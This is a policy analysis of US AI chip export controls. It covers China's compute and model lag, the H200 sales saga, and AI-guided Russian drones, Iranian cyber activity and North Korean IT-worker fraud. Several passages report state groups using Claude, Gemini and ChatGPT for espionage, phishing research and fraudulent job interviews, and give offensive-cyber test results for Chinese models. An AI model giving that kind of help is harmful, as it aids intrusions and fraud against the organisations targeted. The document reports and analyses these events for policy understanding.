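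Consultants at Futurum are more hopeful for China. In *Escape Velocity*, they put Chinese HBM one generation behind and expect a natural chance for it to catch up in 2028. They also cite Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips, which grew from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Some of that growth came from foreign parts that Huawei can no longer easily replace. Epoch roughly estimates that, even under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory factories, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

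### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and found that the open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. Chinese laboratories now release most of the leading open-weight models, so this comparison is also relevant to China.

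A four-month lag is hard to reconcile with an eight-point gap, because the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and eight points should therefore take about seven months. The difference arises because companies release models every few months, so scores rise in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, by scaling01, explains this problem. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 158 in July, and a Chinese model scores 154 in September. The lag is eight months if measured from the last American model it beats, two months if measured from the first American model that beats it, and five months if measured from April, when a straight line between the American scores passes 154. A change of two or three months in the reported lag may therefore come from the method alone.

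In July 2026, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, put the American lead at six to nine months, Seth reported. That agrees with Epoch's figure. Chhabra said the lead could have been a year to 18 months without distillation, but this is a guess, and it comes from a company that wants the government to act against its Chinese competitors.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, described the gap as "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March. A small difference in score can take months to close, and it can hide large differences on hard tasks. Earlier editions of the index based this comparison on votes from a website where users choose the better of two answers, and most people's questions do not need the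 strongest model.

#### Cyber tests by the British and American governments

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on computer attacks, where a lag gives defenders time to prepare. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026) compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten at a simulated attack on a company network. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched an American model released four months earlier, and on the simulated attack it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

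The institute then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and must build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, running code of its own choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average.
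- "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. The two best closed models finished six and seven times out of ten.

This gap is wider than the general index suggests, but the comparison has limits. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would get less from them. The simulated network had no defenders. The way the new model was hosted also restricted which tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. That could bias its results, though a British partner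 and a public university test reduce that risk.

Chinese models have kept improving. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a CAISI chart that shows the cyber abilities of both US and Chinese models rising since early 2025. A lag that stayed at seven months would mean that Chinese models are improving as fast as US ones.

### What does the Chinese military buy?

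There is much less evidence about military use. The best public source is purchase notices from units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state arms companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI contracts in such records from 2020, for goods ranging from autonomous vehicles to software for maintenance, intelligence analysis and electronic warfare. In a follow-up, CSET could identify 97 AI chips in the records, nearly all designed by American companies. For 2023 and 2024, it counted 2,857 award notices for AI-related work, and many of the winners were civilian companies and universities.

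These records show that the PLA wants AI for many purposes and draws on civilian suppliers to get it. They leave unclear whether the products work or whether units use them, and they probably omit the most sensitive purchases. The counts come from different searches, so they cannot show whether the controls reduced military buying. The 2020 records predate the chip controls and show only that the PLA relied on American designs then.

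The controls probably have little effect on the PLA in the short run. China had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. A military programme that needed 10,000 of them would use 0.6 per cent of the stock, and Beijing could give it priority over commercial users such as shopping sites. The controls reduce the total supply, so they affect low-priority civilian users first.

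Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, also expects a delayed effect. In *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (Defense Priorities, 2024), she judged that the December 2024 controls would not stop technologies due by 2027, the year by which US intelligence agencies believe China's leader wants the PLA ready for an operation against Taiwan. She thought the controls were aimed at capabilities that would be ready in 2035. If she is right, it is too early to judge the policy by its military results.

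A state can also use AI without buying any chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group used an American company's chips, so a shortage in China did not affect the campaign.

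### The comparison nobody can make

None of these measurements gives the effect of the controls. For models, that effect would be:

**effect = lag with the controls − lag without them**

Chinese models trail by about seven months, but nobody can observe how far they would have trailed without the controls. The controls added four months if the gap would otherwise have been three months, and nothing if it would have been seven anyway.

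A small lag does not show that the controls failed, because Chinese laboratories had other sources of compute and knowledge, including chips bought before the rules, smuggled chips, rented chips, distillation and published research. China had also legally imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI. A lag measured while all these sources were available is weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

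The quality of the best model is also only one measure of an AI industry, and revenue is another. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A chip shortage limits how many customers a company can serve, so some of its effect may be on how widely China uses AI rather than on test scores. Lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China could also explain part of the revenue gap.

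A shortage of chips in China does not show that the controls worked. American technology companies have far more money to spend on data centres than their Chinese rivals, so they would own more chips even in a free market. Huawei started behind Nvidia, and China already lacked the best lithography machines before October 2022. Beijing has also restricted imports of American chips.

Evidence about how a shortage affects particular developers comes closer to showing cause. When DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as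 buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for some years. This evidence supports the claim that the controls delay Chinese developers, but does not show by how much. It also suggests a long-term disadvantage for the United States, because each developer that has to use Ascend helps Huawei find and fix the faults.

### The H200 sales

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. This policy change might have provided better evidence of the controls' effect. The H200 was then one generation behind Nvidia's best chips and roughly six times as powerful as the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials appear to have concluded that selling it while withholding newer chips could slow China's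 drive for independence without giving up the American lead.

The figures that followed look contradictory because they describe different stages of the same trade.

| Date | Stage | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Chinese companies' orders | More than 2 million H200s |
| By May 2026 | US licence applications for AI chips | 3.4 million |
| By May 2026 | US approvals | Nearly 880,000, including 272,000 for four named companies |
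| Mid-May 2026 | Deliveries | None |
| July 2026 | Total that Beijing was reportedly ready to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Quarter to late July 2026 | Nvidia's licensed sales to China | Under 1% of its data-centre revenue |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia's licensed sales to China | $2.4 billion |
| November 2026 | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia announces that it has stopped shipping | No further sales in its forecast |

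Washington set the first limit on how many chips Chinese firms could buy. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports the approvals, using licensing data that a House committee released in November. Tencent received permission for 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, which had wanted roughly 950,000, received permission for 75,000. The remaining 47,000 were for Baidu and the carmaker BYD. These totals cover both AMD's and Nvidia's chips. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) had reported a ceiling of 75,000 per customer. Tencent might have exceeded it by buying from both manufacturers, but the data do not show which chips each company sought.

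Two US departments have treated the same Chinese buyers differently. The government licensed sales of these chips to Tencent, although the Pentagon had put the company on its list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military in January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew the updated list, and named the three again in June, after the approvals. The listings do not show that the PLA would have used the chips.

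Beijing set the second limit on China's access to H200 chips. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) described Nvidia's plan to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 of the chips before the Lunar New Year. Chinese officials were meanwhile considering whether to require buyers to purchase a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. By May, Chinese companies had pulled back from buying H200s after guidance from the government. In July, officials were ready to allow in a limited number for training models, but they wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese processors.

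*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA, says that as of November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people.

ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting, put the price of an H200 at about $27,000 in December 2025. At that price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China would cover about 89,000 chips, well below Beijing's reported ceiling of 200,000. This estimate is rough because, according to Financial Express, the sales figure includes other products of the same generation. The Hong Kong stock would be worth about $16 billion, far more than those sales. Either most of the stockpiled chips had not yet been counted as sales,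 or the reported number of them is too high.

Nvidia has not explained why it stopped. Possible reasons include Beijing's limits and pressure from Congress. The decision became public a week after the company removed Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate of sales to China, as chief executive. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times.

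### Should the United States sell China older chips?

Supporters of the sales make three main arguments. The sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and software, which gives Washington something to withdraw later. They also bring in money, and the government would receive about $600 million if it collected its full 25 per cent on $2.4 billion. Finally, they take customers from Huawei, leaving it with less revenue to invest and fewer developers to improve its software. Nvidia has argued that blocking all exports only helped foreign competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

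Huang and Kessler both have a stake in the answer. Nvidia once held about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and Huang estimated that the country's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. Kessler was defending his own bureau's rule, and the administration he serves receives part of the proceeds.

Opponents of the sales reply that compute is what China lacks most, so the United States should not supply it. The scale of the approved sales supports their argument. An H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as an H100, so the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington approved would have added about as much processing power as Huawei's estimated output for 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argued for keeping the controls. He had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so he was also defending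 a policy of the government he had served. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories that would receive the chips, also supports the controls.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, disputes the claim about Huawei. In an analysis of a proposed sale of a newer Nvidia chip, IFP argued that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, whatever Nvidia does. IFP also predicted that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese suppliers. On this view, American sales give China more computing power without taking much business from Huawei.

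Beijing's conduct since December fits that prediction. Chinese officials apparently agree with the American supporters of the exports that imported chips would slow Chinese chipmakers, so they kept most of them out. It is hard to make China dependent on American chips when Beijing understands the plan and can block the imports.

Supporters can answer that earlier American restrictions caused this distrust in Beijing. After Washington's reversals over the H20, Chinese buyers had reason to look for another supplier. If sales had continued uninterrupted since 2022, Chinese companies might have kept buying from Nvidia. But China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls, so its government would probably have supported Huawei anyway.

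The episode shows that Chinese companies want far more American compute than either government will allow. They applied for 3.4 million chips, and by the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, or $900,000, on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year before. That price reflects Chinese as well as American restrictions, because Washington had already licensed the H200 and Beijing was holding it back.

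Too few chips arrived for the episode to show whether large sales would create dependence or speed up Chinese models. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, a weaker product that complies with the American rules, may provide a larger test. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended that month.

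## What do the controls achieve against Russia, Iran and North Korea?

Chinese companies have applied to buy millions of American AI chips, but Russia, Iran and North Korea have no industry that could use so many. They mostly use AI to guide drones, prepare computer intrusions and get jobs under false names, none of which requires a large data centre. The AI chip rules apply to all three, but broader restrictions on ordinary electronics, machine tools, oil and banking affect them more.

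### Russia: fewer parts, mostly through China

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies extended their controls to a large part of ordinary industrial trade. Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls* (2025) describes a US licence requirement that covers direct exports, indirect exports and sales from one foreign country to another.

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan also share the Common High Priority List, which covers 50 kinds of goods that Russia's arms makers particularly need. Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High-Priority Items* (2023) explains that every item on the list needs a US licence to be shipped to Russia or Belarus. The list identifies goods by the codes on customs forms, so a bank or a customs officer can look for suspicious shipments without knowing much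 about electronics. BIS puts integrated circuits in the top tier because Russia's precision weapons depend on them, Russia lacks domestic production and few companies elsewhere make them. Lower tiers include navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers rely on what its trading partners report. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Russia's imports of listed goods had fallen by more than half in value, although its arms factories needed more of them. Direct sales from the countries that impose the controls almost stopped, and China's share of the imports rose from 25–30 per cent to 75–85 per cent. Both work at the KSE Institute in Kyiv, which has an interest in effective sanctions, but most of their data come from other governments' customs records.

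The total hides large differences between goods.

| Goods | Main sources before the invasion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Static converters, which change one type of electric current to another | China and the sanctioning countries, about equally | China replaced nearly all the lost supply |
| Parts for radar, transmitters and displays | China (39%), Vietnam and the sanctioning countries | China's share rose to 81%, but the value of its sales fell by more than half |
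| Processors and other integrated circuits | Largely the sanctioning countries | Hong Kong took over their sales |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | Overwhelmingly the sanctioning countries | Russia turned to China and imported more than before |

Machine tools are the worst result for the controls, because a factory that has them can go on making weapon parts for years.

Other estimates of China's share range widely. The Moscow Times' *China Now Supplies 90% of Russia's Sanctioned Tech Imports* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the 90 per cent figure. In Ukrinform's *Russia receives about 60% of critical components for defense industry from China*, Ukraine's sanctions envoy says that China supplies at least 60 per cent of components and production tools, and that Russia stockpiled a lot before the invasion. These estimates cover different goods, and they describe where shipments came from,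 which may not be where the parts originated.

The evidence from battlefield wreckage is very different. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, counted 705 components that support AI functions in Russian unmanned systems. US-based companies accounted for 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of all components. Both findings can be true if traders in China and Hong Kong resell American brands, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many processors reach Russia this way.

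### What Russia pays

A Bank of Finland study found that the prices of Chinese goods subject to export controls rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9 per cent for everyone else (The Moscow Times, 2025). If quality stayed the same, a Russian factory could buy only 53 per cent as many of these goods in 2024 as in 2021 with the same money.

Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for listed goods, a premium of about 300 per cent. They also estimate that, across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 per cent above world prices for most of the war. Both estimates can be true if China usually charges less than the world price. If China sold a bearing for $1 to most customers and $4 to Russia, and the average world price were $3, Russia would pay 300 per cent more than China's other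 customers but only 33 per cent more than the world price. Russia also buys some electronics from non-Chinese suppliers at little or no premium, which lowers the overall figure.

Neither premium directly measures what the controls cost Russia. Russia already paid extra for Chinese goods in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better ones, and the results depend heavily on how researchers treat odd prices in the customs data.

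Delay is harder to measure than price, because nobody knows when Russia would have fielded a given weapon without the controls. The drone maker Kronshtadt is the company most likely to have been hurt by them. Bondar describes a company that depended on foreign parts, lost its main investor and by August 2025 seemed headed for bankruptcy. But Kronshtadt had also promised drone swarms that it apparently never fielded, and other Russian drone makers did much better under the same sanctions.

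The controls have changed the conduct of some of Russia's suppliers more clearly than that of Russia itself, which has continued the war. *Export Controls Have Reduced but Not Eliminated Russia's Access to War-Critical Technology* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) credits the threat of US secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreigners who deal with sanctioned buyers, with curbing the trade in cases such as India in 2024. A bank in Mumbai that needs dollars has a very large *C* in the deterrence inequality. Chinese sellers reacted less visibly. If they had wanted more money for a greater risk, the premium that Russia paid China might have risen after Washington authorised sanctions on foreign banks in December 2023, but it did not rise in the following months. European governments hesitate to impose major sanctions on Beijing because they fear economic retaliation, according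 to The Moscow Times (2026).

### AI guidance in Russian drones

Russia does not try to compete in the most advanced models. Bondar describes Russian developers adapting open-weight models instead, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. The government's AI strategy aims to raise domestic computing capacity to one exaflop, a quintillion operations per second, by 2030. That would equal about 1,000 H100s if the target refers to 16-bit operations, or about 15,000 if it refers to the 64-bit operations used to rank supercomputers. Either number is a tiny fraction of China's stock of AI chips.

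Russia has made more progress with small models in weapons. The V2U attack drone carries a camera and a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other machines. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, it probably navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the ground, so it can fly where Ukraine jams satellite signals. The software can also pick out vehicles and people by contrast, shape and movement.

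Bondar thinks the V2U is likely a fully autonomous weapon, partly because intercepted examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But Ukrainian intelligence found a mobile-data modem in the example Defence Blog describes, so an operator could have flown that drone remotely. Russia may have built versions with and without the link. The evidence that V2Us cooperate is weaker. They fly in groups of six or seven with distinctive wing markings, and Bondar infers that the drones may use their cameras to recognise one another by these markings.

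A strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is better documented. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Russian operators launched a Molniya drone towards a petrol station, and its onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, selected the final aim point. The drone struck an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below. Investigators could read the targeting code because the module was unencrypted.

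In June 2025, Stepanenko judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that neither side had made a decisive advance with AI drones. In September 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, the American analyst Rob Lee said that by December Russia was attacking Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniya drones and Kyiv with Gerans, its version of an Iranian attack drone. He also said that automatic target recognition still makes many errors. A chip shortage is unlikely to be the cause, because the drones that make these errors already have the chip they need.

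### Why the chip rules miss a $249 computer

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of fast chips, but the vision software in a drone uses a much smaller model. Engineers can adapt a free model or train their own on a few ordinary graphics cards, then run it on a single small chip.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the computer in Russia's new S-71M cruise missile as a Jetson Orin NX. At launch, Nvidia advertised that model's speed as 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of at most 800, half the lowest threshold in the 2023 rules. If BIS lowered the threshold enough to cover the module, it would also have to license ordinary gaming cards worldwide.

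Supplying a Jetson to a Russian arms maker is already illegal under the separate rules on Russia, but those rules are hard to enforce. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell the modules in Russia and cannot track them after a sale, and that many resellers offer used ones. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons: the V2U, the Molniya, an upgraded Shahed and the S-71M. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* describes a different Jetson module in an older Russian weapon. HotHardware reports that the processor in the missile dates from 2025, so it cannot have come from a pre-war stockpile.

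Price hardly limits such purchases. A draft Russian strategy sets a target of about 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030. Putting a Jetson Orin in each year's aircraft would cost about $32 million at the lowest price of $249, and about $130 million at four times that price. A country at war can afford either. The location checks that Congress is considering for AI chips would not help either, because a module inside a missile does not need to respond to the remote server that checks its location.

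Controls on small parts can still make production slower and more expensive, especially when a weapon needs many different foreign components. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia still cannot fully replace foreign technology with its own, according to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. The agency wants tougher sanctions, which gives it a reason to say this, but the foreign parts it keeps finding in new weapons support the claim.

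### Iran: drones, cyber operations and the 2026 war

The United States has had sanctions of some kind on Iran since 1979. American companies now need permission to sell almost anything to Iran, and since 2023 a rule has covered foreign-made drone parts that depend on American technology. The United Nations restored sanctions in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany declared Iran in breach of the 2015 nuclear agreement. Russia and China do not recognise the restored sanctions.

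The embargo has not kept American technology out of Iran's drones. In December 2024, US prosecutors charged two men with obtaining American electronics for an Iranian company that makes navigation systems. The prosecutors alleged that the company's system guided the drone that killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024.

Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, does not need AI, because it flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes one with a Jetson module to find its target in the last part of the flight. Some analysts thought Iran had delivered this drone fully assembled, which would be the first such delivery since 2023. If they are right, Iran may be installing American AI modules itself. But Russia makes its own Shaheds and uses the same module in other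 weapons, so Russian engineers could have added it.

Iran's use of commercial AI models is easier to document. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other country's state-backed hackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes a later case in which the Iranian group APT42 used AI to search for official email addresses. This is modest help, but tricking an employee into giving up a password is often easier than breaking into a network. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts linked to an Iranian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write social media posts.

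Sanctions cost Iran money. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025) describes a "shadow fleet" of tankers that carries Iranian and Russian oil to independent Chinese refineries, which buy it at a discount. Payments pass through small banks and shell companies, many of them in Hong Kong. Iran therefore earns less for its oil and pays more people to handle the trade. How much of this loss comes out of its drone budget is unknown.

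The 2026 war is poor evidence of what the technology controls had achieved, because fighting destroys factories and uses up weapons, and analysts cannot easily separate those losses from the effects of an embargo. The war did show how pressure on one of these states can relieve another. Hilgenstock, Pavytska and Talalaievskyi (2026), in *Russia Chartbook*, report that Russia's oil export price rose from $43.7 a barrel in January to $95.1 in April, which made the Chinese premium easier to pay. The disruption to energy supplies also prevented tougher measures against Russian energy exports, according to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026), although Russia's economy was still stagnating in August.

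Economic pressure helped change Iran's conduct once. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the pressure came from restrictions on oil and banking, and other governments had joined in. Iran was also assured of relief if it complied, and Schelling thought every threat needs such an assurance. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the agreement's limits. By contrast, Washington has not offered to lift its controls on drone parts in return for a particular change in how Iran uses its drones.

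### North Korea: stolen money and false identities

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and has since banned most of its main exports. The Council also ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. With few legal ways to earn foreign currency, North Korea steals it or sends people abroad to work under false identities.

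WorldECR's *North Korea stole $2.84b in crypto over 21 months* (2025) reports that North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department later alleged another $400 million in thefts, which brought the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). But $1.4 billion of this came from one attack, on the exchange Bybit in February. Without that attack, the 2025 total would be about $650 million, little more than half the 2024 figure. The record total therefore does not show that North Korea was stealing more in general, and none of these figures measures AI's contribution.

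AI's contribution to employment fraud is clearer. North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers to at least eight countries. Most are in China, with others in Russia, Laos, Cambodia and parts of Africa, according to The Express Tribune's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN curbs* (2025). Many take remote jobs with foreign companies, pretend to live elsewhere and send most of their pay to the government.

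Microsoft reported in June 2025 that these workers used AI to put their faces into stolen identity documents and were experimenting with voice-changing software. It had suspended 3,000 of their email accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic described workers who could not write basic code or professional English on their own and used Claude to pass interviews and then to do the job. OpenAI also closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to produce CVs for similar schemes, though it was less certain that North Korea was responsible.

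North Korea used to need years to train people for this work, but a hosted model can now replace part of that training. An embargo on computers does little to prevent this, because the worker may be in a Chinese city with an ordinary laptop. Employers can do more, for example by checking identities in person and looking for company laptops that someone operates remotely.

North Korean hackers also use AI to prepare attacks. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* reports that a group called UNC2970 used Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets.

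There is much less evidence about North Korea's AI-equipped drones. State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI. That September, he called for faster work on AI for drones. The published photographs show drones hitting targets, but not what guided them. The claim that they use AI is believable, since suitable modules are cheap and Russia has obtained many, but nobody outside the country has confirmed it.

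#### Monitoring after the UN panel

A UN panel of experts used to investigate how states evaded these sanctions. Its mandate ended on 30 April 2024 after Russia vetoed an extension, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In October 2024, 11 countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and Britain. By May 2026 it had published one report on North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and another on cyber operations and IT workers.

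The new team can publish without Russian or Chinese consent. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) considered the team's second report one of the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber operations. But the UN panel's findings were harder to dismiss as one-sided because the panel included Chinese and Russian experts. North Korea calls the new team illegal, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. The team also has less standing than the panel had to question China and Russia, where many of North Korea's IT workers live.

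Sanctions have not persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. They may have pushed it further into theft by cutting off legal sources of income, although a government that can steal $1.4 billion in one attack might do so even without sanctions.

### What the AI companies can detect

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic report the misuse they find on their own services, so their reports give only a minimum. The reports leave out intruders whose accounts look ordinary and groups that run Qwen or Llama on their own computers. Comparisons between countries are unreliable for the same reason. Google's finding about Iranian groups may mean that they used Gemini more than other groups did, or that they did less to hide their use.

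A count of detected users also shows little about how much AI helped them. Google reported in February 2026 that it had not seen state groups gain breakthrough capabilities, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models. Both statements can be true, because a group that writes convincing emails faster can attack more people without inventing a new kind of attack. There are also signs of newer methods, as Google (2025) had already found malware that used AI to change its own code during an attack to avoid detection. Google sells both AI models and protection against hackers, which gives it a reason to play down the risk from AI models and stress the risk from hackers.

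Closing an account interrupts a group's work and may expose the rest of its operation to investigators. But a somewhat weaker open-weight model is good enough for writing emails or researching an employer.

### What the four states give one another

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade in weapons, parts and labour, but the public evidence does not support accounts that treat this trade as a single system for sharing military AI.

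| From and to | Well documented | Alleged or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Iran to Russia | Shahed drones and the design that Russia now builds as the Geran | New deliveries of complete drones since 2025 |
| China to Russia | Electronics, machine tools and drone antennas | Satellite intelligence, according to unnamed officials |
| North Korea to Russia | Soldiers, artillery shells and missiles | Data from North Korean units about drone warfare |
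| Russia to North Korea | Air-defence and electronic-warfare equipment | Help with making attack drones |
| China to Iran | Payment for sanctioned oil | Help with AI for weapons |

Even when a sale is well documented, it may not be clear what a government intended. For Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026), a journalist posed as a Russian military contractor and contacted Harxon, a Chinese maker of satellite-navigation antennas. Harxon admitted working with the Russian factory that builds Geran drones and let him order a large shipment of anti-jamming antennas through a shell company. Nordsint found that antennas from Harxon and the shell company made up most of the satellite-navigation systems in Geran debris. But Harxon had labelled its exports as farm equipment to get around China's ban on selling such goods to military users. Beijing may tolerate the trade, and it could probably enforce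 its ban more strictly, but the case does not show that Chinese officials ordered the sales.

Anyone can download Qwen and DeepSeek, so Russian developers' use of them is not evidence of military cooperation with Beijing. Finding targeting software or training images from one state's weapons in another state's weapons would be a stronger sign. The drone with the Jetson module might be an example if it came from Iran with its software installed, but that remains a guess based on its parts.

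The trade gives China influence over Russia's arms production. Risinger and Hilgenstock note that Russia has almost no alternative to Chinese machine tools and has to accept the price. The United States and its allies ended nearly all their direct trade with Russia in these goods in 2022, so they can now affect the supply mainly by pressuring Chinese companies and banks.

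## Do the controls invite retaliation or raise the risk of war?

Pressure on Chinese companies carries a risk of trade retaliation that pressure on Iran or North Korea does not, because American factories depend on materials that come mainly from China. Beijing has restricted exports of several of these materials since 2023, partly in response to American export controls. Some critics of the controls also fear that cutting China off from advanced chips could lead it to attack Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them. There is good evidence of the trade retaliation, but the argument about Taiwan rests largely on reasoning.

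### Three uses of an export control

A government can use an export control as a threat, as something to trade away, or as a lasting limit on what a rival has. Each use depends on the rival believing something different.

| Use | What the rival must believe |
|---|---|
| Threat | The control will come if it misbehaves, and will not come if it behaves |
| Bargaining chip | The control will end if it makes a particular concession |
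| Lasting denial | The control will stay, whatever it offers |

A rival cannot believe both that a concession would end a control and that no concession would.

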